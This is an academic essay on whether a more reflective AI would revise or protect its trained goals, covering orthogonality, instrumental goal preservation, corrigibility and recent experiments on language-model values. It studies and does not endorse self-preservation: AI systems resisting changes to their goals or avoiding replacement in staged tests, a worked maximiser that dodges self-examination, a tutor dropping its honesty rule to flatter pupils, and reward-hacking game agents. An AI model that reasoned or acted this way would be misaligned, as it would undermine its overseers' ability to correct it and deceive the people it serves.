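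A music teacher who is angry with a pupil wonders whether to write him a bad report. She knows she is angry, so she considers whether he deserves one. As she does, she keeps remembering his missed lessons, and his excuses seem weaker than they did last week. She decides that he does deserve it and believes she has set her anger aside, but her anger has affected her judgement throughout, and reflection has only made her more confident.

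Katsafanas's point fits the biased weighing of reasons that Stanley and colleagues found in 2018. It also means that a motive's force can affect whether it keeps its authority. A person is then least likely to reject the ends that move her most, and she may mistake their influence on her for the strength of her reasons.

Korsgaard could reply that the teacher still has to settle the question by what seems to her a reason, even if she sees into herself imperfectly. And since influence is not compulsion, a teacher who suspects that she is being unfair can wait until the morning or show the report to a colleague. These precautions work well against anger, which usually passes, but much less well against a love that someone's father began to encourage when she was six, because that love lasts.

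### Doris and the reflectivists

John Doris, an American philosopher who draws heavily on psychology, goes further in Talking to Our Selves (2015). He attacks what he calls reflectivism, the view that people exercise agency when self-conscious and reasonably accurate reflection orders what they think and do. In one of his examples, people in a university coffee room paid for their drinks through an honesty box. Researchers alternated pictures of flowers and pictures of eyes on the price notice, and people paid nearly three times as much for what they drank in the weeks with eyes.

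Few of those people would have said they paid because of a photograph. Doris calls a cause of behaviour a defeater if the person, knowing about it, would not accept it as a reason for what she did. For a reflectivist, someone moved by a defeater is not exercising agency. Doris argues that since people usually can't tell whether a defeater is at work, a reflectivist can almost never be confident that anybody is exercising agency.

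A reflectivist can dispute the example, since later attempts to reproduce the effect of watching eyes have had mixed results. Even if the effect is real, the eyes may have worked by reminding people that they ought to pay, which is a reason they would happily accept. Doris could answer that it is still odd for the strength of that reason to depend on which picture is displayed. But a small influence from the picture doesn't show that reasons had no influence, and most people who drank the coffee would presumably have paid something when the picture showed flowers.

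Doris thinks a person exercises agency when what she does expresses her values, whether or not she understands herself accurately. People work out what they value largely by explaining themselves to one another, and the explanations can help even when they are partly invented. A man who tells his friends that he gave up smoking for his daughter's sake may be wrong about his motives, but telling them will make it harder for him to smoke in front of them.

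On this view, it was fairly normal for the Swedish participants to make up a case for an answer they found on the page. A reflectivist will object that their arguments reflected the experimenters' trick and not their values, and Doris has to explain the difference. He can reasonably answer that a person's values show over time in what they keep doing and defending. But then nobody can tell from a single act of reflection whether someone has lost a value or only says they have.

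Reflectivists can reply that a judgement can defeat a desire without dissolving it. An alcoholic may crave drink for years after deciding that drinking is ruining him. Because of that judgement, he keeps no bottles in the house, takes another road home and goes to meetings where people will notice if he is absent. His judgement controls what he does by changing his circumstances, and the craving may later weaken for lack of opportunity.

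The cellist could do the same. If she is sure playing is not worth her evenings, she can lend the cello to a pupil, tell her friends why, and take on something else that starts at eight. Her friends will probably help more than further reflection would, because they will ask about her decision. She may still miss the cello, but in a year or two she will have better evidence of whether she misses the playing or only the habit.

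## The argument that a more reflective AI would revise its trained goals

Nobody asked the cellist at six whether she wanted to love the cello, and nobody asks an AI system which goals it would like its training to give it. Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent system would examine those goals and give up the ones it could not justify. In Watson's and Korsgaard's terms, the argument has five premises:

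1. The system values its ends, meaning that it holds them to be worth pursuing and is not merely driven by them.
2. To value an end is partly to judge that there are reasons for it, so a system that comes to judge that there are none stops valuing it.
3. A system that reflects more examines more of its ends.
4. Some trained goals have no good reasons behind them, and a system that examines such a goal will find this out.
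5. An end that the system has rejected stops guiding what it does.

It follows that a system that reflects more will revise more of its trained goals.

Anyone who sides with Frankfurt will reject the premise that valuing depends on reasons, at least for the system's deepest ends. The premise that rejected ends stop guiding action is doubtful even for people, who may crave a drink for years after deciding not to drink. The first premise is the hardest to assess, because a system could pursue a goal skillfully and hold no view about whether it is worthwhile.

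### Reflection as part of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) offer one defence of the conclusion in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, a reply to the claim that AI might wipe out humanity. They reconstruct that claim from two assumptions. The first is that superintelligent AI, which would greatly exceed human beings in virtually every domain, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each is true on some reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means having a mind like ours, only much better, and in the second it means skill at finding means to a goal that somebody else has set. They argue that an agent with the first kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals.

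The evidence for this argument is that people revise the goals they were taught. Someone whose parents taught her that the purpose of life was to count grains of sand could think about this and stop counting. To block the argument, an opponent would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they could but would not, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but fail to act on the result. Human beings are counterexamples to all four claims. But this shows only that an intelligent agent can revise its goals. Plenty of clever people never question what they live for, so human behaviour is much weaker evidence that greater intelligence brings more revision.

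Müller and Cannon have a better argument, based on what a dangerous AI would have to be able to think about. A chess program only optimises its moves. It could threaten people only if it could consider things beyond the game, such as the fact that it cannot win once somebody has turned it off. People think beyond games all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Suppose a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, worked out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why, if it can think of that, it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

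They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who may see that she should lose a battle in order to win the war. The comparison shows a limit of the argument, because the general gives up the battle for the sake of the war and never asks whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, the adult who lets the child win already cared about the child. On Watson's account, a person can disclaim an end only from the standpoint of her other ends, so a system whose one final end was winning at Go would have no standpoint from which to disclaim it. The argument is more plausible for a system with many ends, some of which may count against others.

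In Superintelligence as Superethical (2017), the American philosopher Steve Petersen gives a reason to expect an AI to have complicated ends. Programmers cannot write down a goal as complex as human welfare, so a system would have to learn it, and Petersen argues that learning such a goal is in effect reasoning about what one's goals are. He also argues that a superintelligence would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning might turn out to be ethical. This move from one agent's goals to another's faces the same difficulty as Korsgaard's step from the Mafioso's humanity to his rival's. A system might also learn what human beings value without adopting those values, much as an anthropologist learns a religion without joining it.

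Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Such an AI would be autonomous in the philosophical sense of deciding what its own goal will be, which is stronger than the engineering sense of operating without human guidance. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI think no system could rationally change its final goal, because doing so would be a bad way to achieve that goal. Totschnig replies that this view rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values.

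Suppose a tutoring system has the goal that its pupils learn concepts, and counts a concept as learned when a pupil answers a question about it correctly. It later discovers that pupils forget half of these answers within a month. Its goal leaves open whether learning means answering today or remembering next month, so the system has to decide by drawing on whatever else it values. Even if each such decision looks like a clarification of the old goal, many of them together could leave the system pursuing something its developers would not recognise.

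One version of the argument, which circulates on internet forums, holds that a system that can rewrite itself will examine its code and find the part that represents its goal. On this view, it will see that a representation can be inaccurate, suspect that its makers wrote the goal down badly, and try to work out what they meant. The usual reply is that a system would do this only if it already cared about what its makers meant. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection favored traits that helped their ancestors leave descendants do not conclude that they have misread their own purpose.

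Wright and Sparks (2023) propose in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that designers build machines that reason about which ends to adopt. They would not call a machine intelligent if it pursued pointless ends, however efficiently. Their proposal is about what people should build, so it gives us no reason to expect that a machine built in some other way would question its ends.

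### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing view its name. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. A superintelligence could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very stupid system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

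Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He points out that even if some beliefs can motivate an agent, it might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like our beliefs and desires.

Bostrom does not need to decide whether strange ends are irrational, because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational and still plan very well. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, makes the same point about an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Defining "intelligent" to exclude this system would not make it any less powerful. This is a good answer to Wright and Sparks if they mean to reassure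 us, though they are mainly telling designers what to aim for.

Yudkowsky also argues that such a system would not need some peculiar blindness to how pointless paperclips are. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could easily work out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem and could solve it equally well. It could know everything people think about the pointlessness of paperclips without changing its plans, because none of it bears on which plan produces more of them.

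Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he argues that anyone who denies this must accept that, for some goal, a human society with a million years, enormous resources and a strong desire to build an efficient system with that goal would still fail.

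He also imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone did this or that. If we connected it to an ordinary system with any goal, that system could ask about each available action and take the one that served its goal best. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. The example is persuasive, and it shows one way to build a system to which the argument for revision does not apply. The Oracle only makes predictions, and the other system only has to compare them with its goal, so neither has to judge that the goal is worthwhile.

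The orthogonality thesis, however, is about what could exist, while the argument for revision is about what reflective systems would do. Both could be true if most of the systems people actually train were likely to question their goals. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports some support for this possibility from the philosopher Peter Railton. Drawing partly on research on psychopaths, Railton suggests that the abilities to respond to evidence and to ethically important features of a situation may develop together, so designers could not easily remove one without damaging the other.

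Dung replies that moral understanding, unlike a final goal, is an ability. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and have no interest in following their recommendations. He takes reinforcement learning as some evidence that abilities and goals are independent. In this method, developers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can. It can make systems excellent at pursuing very different rewards, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems, for example, became very good at collecting points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

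This evidence comes from narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. He also assumes that a system's reward determines its goal. That is easier to accept for a program that plays one video game than for a language model, which learns most of what it can do by predicting human writing.

### Why a system might protect its goals

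Even a system that could question its goals might have a motive to keep them. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on such tendencies, which Omohundro called "basic drives" and expected to find in advanced AI unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to be killed and expects that he would kill people after taking it.

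We can see how this works by giving the tutoring system some invented numbers. Suppose its developers trained it to value each minute that a pupil spends in a session at 1 point and each concept the pupil learns at 10 points:

score = minutes + 10 × concepts learned

The system is considering two plans for tonight's session. Plan A keeps the pupil busy for 60 minutes and teaches him 2 concepts, while Plan B takes 20 minutes and teaches him 5. Suppose the system looks for a reason to value the minutes themselves and finds none.

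| How the system scores a session | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present weights | 60 + 20 = 80 | 20 + 50 = 70 | A |
| With no weight on minutes | 20 | 50 | B |

If the system gave up its weight on minutes, it would choose plan B, and the pupil would learn more than twice as much. But plan B scores only 70 by its present weights, so the revision would lose it 10 points tonight and 3,650 over a year of daily sessions. A system that maximises its score by its present weights will resist the revision, even though it found no reason for the weight on minutes.

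The result depends on the system valuing minutes as a final end. If it valued them only as a sign that the pupil was paying attention, and attention as a means to learning, it would stop pursuing them once it discovered that long sessions did not help. Bostrom stresses that an agent's reason to prevent changes to its goals applies only to its final goals, and that an intelligent agent will change its other goals whenever it learns something relevant.

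### Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström used this reasoning to defend the argument that AI could cause human extinction. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) works through the four ways an intelligent agent might fail to act on better goals. Häggström argues that a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, since it can do everything people can do. It would act on whatever goals it had after reflecting, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, and thinks this may depend on its design.

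He is much more confident that the AI would rarely revise its goals. Suppose something leads the paperclip maximiser to ask whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Because it has not yet changed its goal, it will judge what is "better" by the number of paperclips, and it will normally make more paperclips by keeping that goal.

Häggström treats the Go program in the same way. It could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. But if it cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the claim is false, and an intelligent system avoids false conclusions. He suggests that people change their ends so readily because they lack a clear view of what their final goals are, if they have any. He thinks the closest human equivalent to a machine that keeps its goal may be a drug addict who robs his poor mother to buy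 heroin.

This explains why some thoughts would be open to the program and others closed, but only by interpreting "better" as "better for winning at Go", which Watson would not accept. When the cellist asks whether practising is better than watching television, she is not asking which she wants more strongly. Häggström may be right that a paperclip maximiser has no other idea of what is better, but then it does not value paperclips in Watson's sense, and the argument for revision is not about such a system.

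The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence could not rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that a system that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, but only the goal of making them until something worthier came along. He later conceded that this answer was slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

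Häggström also admits that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would move the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but thinks we should not treat the probability as zero. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards the first claim, and about 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgement moves the person who makes it.

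Dung argues that even this last view would not make a superintelligence safe. Philosophers who hold it accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that he is not sincerely making moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and went on killing, but denying its sincerity would not protect its victims. Watson's account of valuing allows a similar reply. If the tutoring system announced that minutes were worthless and kept choosing plan A, we could say that it had stopped valuing minutes, or that it had never sincerely judged them worthless. In either case, it would still be keeping the pupil there after an hour.

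Dung suggests two reasons why people revise their ends when machines might not. The first is that people's only final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise either. This fits badly with ordinary life, since a cellist can play for the sake of playing and still give it up. The second, more plausible suggestion is that the training of many present AI systems may fix their goals by a process that has little to do with their reasoning, while human upbringing may not work this way.

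### When a maximiser would change its goal

The tutoring system might have a reason to give up its weight on minutes even if its only goal is a high score by its present weights. Suppose a school can inspect the weights and will cancel its contract after ten sessions unless the system drops the one on minutes. If the system keeps that weight, it will teach ten sessions worth 80 points each, or 800 in total. If it drops the weight, it will teach 200 sessions worth 70 points each by its present weights, or 14,000. It will therefore drop the weight, whether or not minutes are worth anything.

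Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom mentions similar exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and an agent that discards part of its goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth.

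One of his exceptions matters more for reflection, because an agent may have a final goal about its own goals. His example is an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. Similarly, a system might want to pursue only what it has good reason to pursue. If the tutoring system valued this at 15 points a session, it would get 70 + 15 = 85 points by dropping minutes as a goal and 80 by keeping them, so it would drop them. On this account, reflection can change a system's other ends if training has already made it care about having ends it can justify.

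### The timing problem

The argument for goal preservation assumes that it is irrational for an agent to let its goal change, because doing so is a bad means to that goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). They argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

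Suppose the tutoring system values minutes on Monday and chooses plan A, then loses its interest in them at midnight and chooses plan B on Tuesday. Each day it chooses the best means to the ends it has that day, so it never neglects the means to an end it has. Similarly, a person who loses interest in the cello and sells it is not failing to take the means to playing well, because she no longer wants to play well.

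The argument is most convincing when a goal lapses. It seems less convincing when an agent arranges to lose a goal it still has. Suppose the cellist wants more than anything to play well on Saturday, but on Friday she swallows a pill that will end her interest in music. She still wants to play well when she takes the pill, so she does seem to be neglecting the means to something she wants. Gandhi's refusal of his pill looks sensible for the same reason.

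In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader called the dispute a debate over words. The reader argued that if something wants an outcome the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder, or the way an egoist wants his own pleasure, and that outcome is incompatible with human values, we should be afraid of it. Such an agent will protect what it wants whether or not we say that rationality requires it to.

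Another objection to the paper is that people will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, partly because humans are roughly like this. Such a system would add up the worth of every later state using its current weights. On Monday it would count Tuesday's plan B as 70 points, not 50, and would try to keep its current weight on minutes. It would preserve its goals because of what it wants, even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right about what rationality requires.

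A system that judged each day by the weights it would have on that day would behave no better, because it would have a reason to adopt whatever weights were easiest to satisfy. If it valued minutes at 1,000 points each, an hour-long session would score more than 60,000 points. Neither way of scoring the future resembles asking whether minutes are worth anything.

Sharadin (2024) makes a related challenge about what it means for an action to promote a goal. He argues that accepting either of two accounts of promotion undermines the alarming conclusions people draw from arguments like Omohundro's. If either challenge succeeds, we have one less reason to expect AI systems to guard their goals. But this doesn't give us a reason to expect them to improve those goals, since an agent that may rationally abandon a goal may also rationally keep it. Whether an agent would improve its goals depends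 on whether it chooses its ends for reasons.

### Choosing a revision or reaching a judgement

Bostrom, Häggström and the table of scores all treat a change of goal as an action that the system can assess beforehand. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes this as the popular picture, on which a rational agent never selects an action that will change its goal. On Watson's and Scanlon's accounts, however, giving up an end is not a choice of this kind. Similarly, someone who finds out that her timetable is old stops believing that her train leaves at nine without calculating which belief would serve her best.

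If the system's weight on minutes expresses a judgement that minutes are worthwhile, it loses the weight when it concludes that they are not, and it has no later chance to refuse the change. It may notice that it would have scored 10 points more by its old weights, but it no longer sees a reason to want those points.

A system that wanted to protect its weight on minutes would therefore have to avoid examining it in the first place. Dung thinks a superintelligence might do this, since it could be able to reflect on its final goals without wanting to. Suppose the tutoring system thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an examination would lead it to drop minutes. Dropping minutes would lower its score, by its present weights, from 80 points a session to 70, so it expects the examination to lower its score by 5 points a session. People sometimes avoid scrutiny for similar reasons, as the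 cellist might by turning down dinner with friends who gave up the instrument and are happier for it.

Now suppose instead that the 1 point per minute is the system's estimate of what minutes are really worth, and that it now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are worth nothing. It therefore expects a minute to be worth half a point on average. Plan A comes to 30 + 20 = 50 and plan B to 10 + 50 = 60, so it already prefers plan B. If it examined the question first, it would learn either that minutes are worth a point each and choose plan A for 80, or that they are worth nothing and choose plan B for 50. The average is 65, which is 5 points more than it expects from choosing plan B without examining the question.

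A pure maximiser treats its weights as fixed and sees reflection as a threat to its score, whereas a system that treats its weights as opinions about what is worth doing sees reflection as a way to correct them. Wright and Sparks also connect responding to reasons with uncertainty, though they mean a machine's uncertainty about human ends. They argue that if we aim to build machines that respond to reasons, we can explain why this uncertainty is an important part of intelligence.

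The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that a system values its ends and is not merely driven by them. If the premise is true of a system, goal preservation is a weak objection, because the system has no interest in protecting the weight it gives a goal if it believes that weight is mistaken. Greater intelligence would not make the premise true of a system that is merely driven by its ends. Bostrom's maximiser could become a thousand times better at planning and would only get better at pursuing the same goal. A real system may also fall between the two, treating some of its goals as open to question and others as fixed.

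### What would happen to good goals

The five premises also apply to goals that developers do not regret. Suppose the developers trained the tutoring system never to tell pupils they are doing well when they are not. Honest criticism discourages some pupils, and the system works out that they would learn slightly more if it flattered them. When it examines the rule against flattery, it may find that the rule adds nothing to learning and drop it, just as it dropped minutes.

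A defender can answer that there are good reasons to be honest, so a system that reflected well would keep the rule. But a system acts on the reasons it recognises, and its standards for recognising them also came from training. If training taught it to care about learning and little else, honesty may seem as arbitrary to it as an extra half-hour of screen time. Huckleberry Finn was in a similar position when he judged by his principles that helping Jim escape was wrong.

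Reflection that went well by some objective standard might also lead somewhere people would hate. Müller and Cannon, who think a general intelligence could reach ethical insight, mention some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, though they do not advocate that view. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book Superintelligence in which pleasure is the only good. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure, and human brains are not very efficient at that. Bostrom's proposed compromise was to convert almost the whole accessible universe and leave people the Milky Way.

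Armstrong points out that a system's failure to keep the goals its developers wanted does not show that it will arrive at any particular others. Accidents and faulty design could just as easily leave systems with a wider range of goals. Häggström, taking up a suggestion from Armstrong, considers the intermediate possibility that reflective systems might settle on one of a limited number of final goals, depending on where they start. Developers would then need to find out which starting points lead to good results.

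For most practical purposes, developers want a system that lets them change its goals, which is different from one that changes them itself. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the familiar claim that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to preserve it, and proposes a way to construct goals that don't. The system maximizes only its immediate reward and can refuse any update at no cost. Hudson's method rewards each action as if the system had refused the update, and adds a small bonus if it accepts.

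In a single tutoring session with a 1-point bonus for accepting the change, plan A earns the system 80 points if it refuses and 81 if it accepts. The system therefore teaches as it would have anyway and lets its developers remove the weight on minutes. Hudson's construction also discourages the system from deliberately modifying itself, so a tutor built this way would keep running hour-long sessions until a developer noticed.

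## What present AI systems do when they examine their trained values

We invented the tutoring system, so we could stipulate what it valued, but researchers have to find out what real language models value. Reflection can change a model's trained goal only if the goal is fairly stable, the model can tell that it has the goal, and the model acts differently after examining it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on each of these conditions.

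### Whether models have stable preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models a long series of choices between outcomes. Their list of 500 included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and AIs gaining the right to own property. A model could answer only "A" or "B", so it had no room to reason. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and looked for a set of numbers that would predict the answers. They gave each outcome an average value and a variance, which measures how much its value wavers from one occasion to the next. The predicted chance that a model picks x over y is then

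P(x over y) = Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose a model values the fall in poverty at 2 and the kayak at 0, each with a variance of 1. Dividing 2 by √2 gives 1.41, so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 92 per cent of the time.

In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, numbers fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices better the larger the model was. Large models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60 per cent of the time.

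This is good evidence that the choices form a pattern, but it supports neither revision nor entrenchment. A creature that acted only on its appetites could also rank 500 outcomes consistently, and Watson would say that it valued none of them.

Another of their tests does favour entrenchment. Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which one of the model's own preferences had flipped, and found that larger models were less willing to accept the reversal of their stronger preferences. They caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. We also can't learn much about reflection from this result, because nobody gave the models a reason for the change. A person who values honesty would not want to become indifferent to it, but she might still listen to an argument against it. In staged tests, some models have also acted to keep a goal or to avoid being replaced.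 This too favours entrenchment, though most of the cases that Chin (2026) reviews in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* involve goals that the testers had assigned.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that forced choices reveal stable preferences. *Utility Engineering* had claimed that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the eleven countries from that study on a scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time. Without the midpoint, it favoured some countries again.

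This result may mean that the unequal values were a by-product of forcing a choice, or that the midpoint let GPT-4o give the answer its training rewarded while its other choices still followed a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated the first explanation. They noticed that models without a preference often answer "A" whatever the order of the options, so they averaged over both orders, which counts such answers as indifference. They also remarked that GPT-4o might say it had no such ranking if asked outright.

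Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, varying only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to similar cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, unless the case is unusual. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier list and had another model write six variants of each, three that weakened whatever made the outcome good or bad and three that strengthened it. They had the tested model choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's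 GPT-5.4 models, answering without reasoning, passed 25 to 54 per cent of comparisons.

The test is strict, because a model fails if it picks one version 50 per cent of the time and the next 48 per cent. Still, failures this common suggest that many of the preferences do not rest on a settled view of what makes an outcome worth choosing. A model without such a view may give up a preference in the next conversation without reflecting, which is evidence of neither revision nor entrenchment.

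In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sets of findings. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten basic values, such as security, achievement and tradition, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz had used to compare cultures. Individual answers varied a good deal, but each model's answers clustered around their own centre. For most models, this centre was further from any country's than the two most different countries' centres were from each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values in the sense of a stable structure of preferences.

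Some of their evidence that this structure resists correction is weak, since it comes from a task in which models predicted emojis and repeated the same wrong answers. A stable centre is also compatible with either prediction, since it gives reflection something to work on but doesn't show what reflection would do.

### Whether models can describe what training did to them

A model that cannot detect a trained goal is unlikely to ask whether the goal is good. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) distinguishes four abilities that people often treat as one thing, self-awareness. A system may know facts about systems like itself. It may know that some of these facts apply to it, and act accordingly. It may learn about itself by introspection, from internal information that its training data did not supply. Or it may evaluate itself and change as a result, which Ward calls self-reflection.

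Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, training them further on a narrow set of examples. In one experiment, every example showed a choice of the riskier of two options, but none described this as a policy or mentioned a taste for risk. When the researchers asked the model about itself, it described itself as bold and inclined to take risks. As Ward reports, models could sometimes also tell whether they had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, even when the trigger was absent.

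Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested for introspection more directly in "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025). He identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's processing during an unrelated exchange, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so it was not simply guessing.

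Both results support a condition that the argument for revision needs, but neither shows a model revising its values. Betley's model could report that it liked risk, as the cellist can report that she practises most evenings, but it was not asked whether liking risk was a good idea. Lindsey's model noticed a concept that an experimenter had put into it a moment earlier. A trained preference may be much harder to notice, because it is a lasting tendency spread over a very large number of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

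Reporting a preference also doesn't explain why it is there. The woman with an aversion to divorce knew that she felt it, but had to look to her upbringing to find out why. A model usually has no memory of its training, so it would have to infer the origin of a preference from what it has read about how developers train models.

### Whether thinking first changes a model's values

Developers have trained many recent models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Researchers can often switch this off and compare what a model chooses with and without it.

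Ajayi and colleagues did so for three sizes of GPT-5.4. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each one passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. This is mildly encouraging for the argument for revision, because models that reason seem to respond more reliably to what makes one outcome better than another. But the models were reasoning about the outcomes and not about their own preferences, so the result favours neither side. It also doesn't support the idea that greater capability alone makes a system's values more coherent, since the middle-sized model was the most coherent.

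Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning slightly shifted the values their models expressed. The average score rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and fell by 0.014 for power. For comparison, the people in the survey group most drawn to novelty and excitement score 0.85 for that value. Reasoning also made the models less responsive to pressure. An overall measure of how far descriptions of a situation moved their answers fell from 1.58 to 1.39. Their responses to economic circumstances, social norms and hierarchy weakened by 10 to 14 per cent, but their responses to descriptions of risk strengthened by 13 per cent.

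Greater steadiness under pressure is slight evidence of entrenchment. It could equally be a sign of good judgement, since someone who has thought about her values should be less easily swayed by what her neighbours think. To tell the difference, we would have to test whether the models resist good reasons to change as well as social pressure.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked models to rate job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the average rating on three of the six cultural dimensions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports a similar result for everyday dilemmas. How closely the values inferred from a model's short answers matched those inferred from its long answers depended on how many arguments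 the long answers contained. So deliberation can change what a model appears to value. Neither experiment shows whether the later answer was a correction or just a different answer, so neither favours either side.

The clearest evidence on whether reasoning governs action comes from Rakshit, Zhang and Shen's *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026). They collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each, a model first listed which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave the advice, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another model labelled the values the advice expressed, and Rakshit and colleagues scored how well these matched the first model's list. A perfect match would score 1, and random answers scored about 0.3.

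With reasoning, GPT-4o's match score fell from 0.451 to 0.422. On a sample of 500 situations, two smaller models also declined, Llama 3.1 8B from 0.477 to 0.432 and Qwen3-8B from 0.442 to 0.399. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.477 to 0.498. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training had taught it to prefer socially acceptable answers. Correcting the reasoning helped less than rewriting the finished advice.

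This counts against the premise that an end stops guiding a system once the system has rejected it, because what a model concludes in its reasoning may not control what it does next. The experiment favours neither revision nor entrenchment. Rakshit and colleagues compared the model's advice with values it had stated without this reasoning. If the four steps of thought had changed its mind about which values mattered, its advice would have matched those values less well, and the score would have counted this as a failure.

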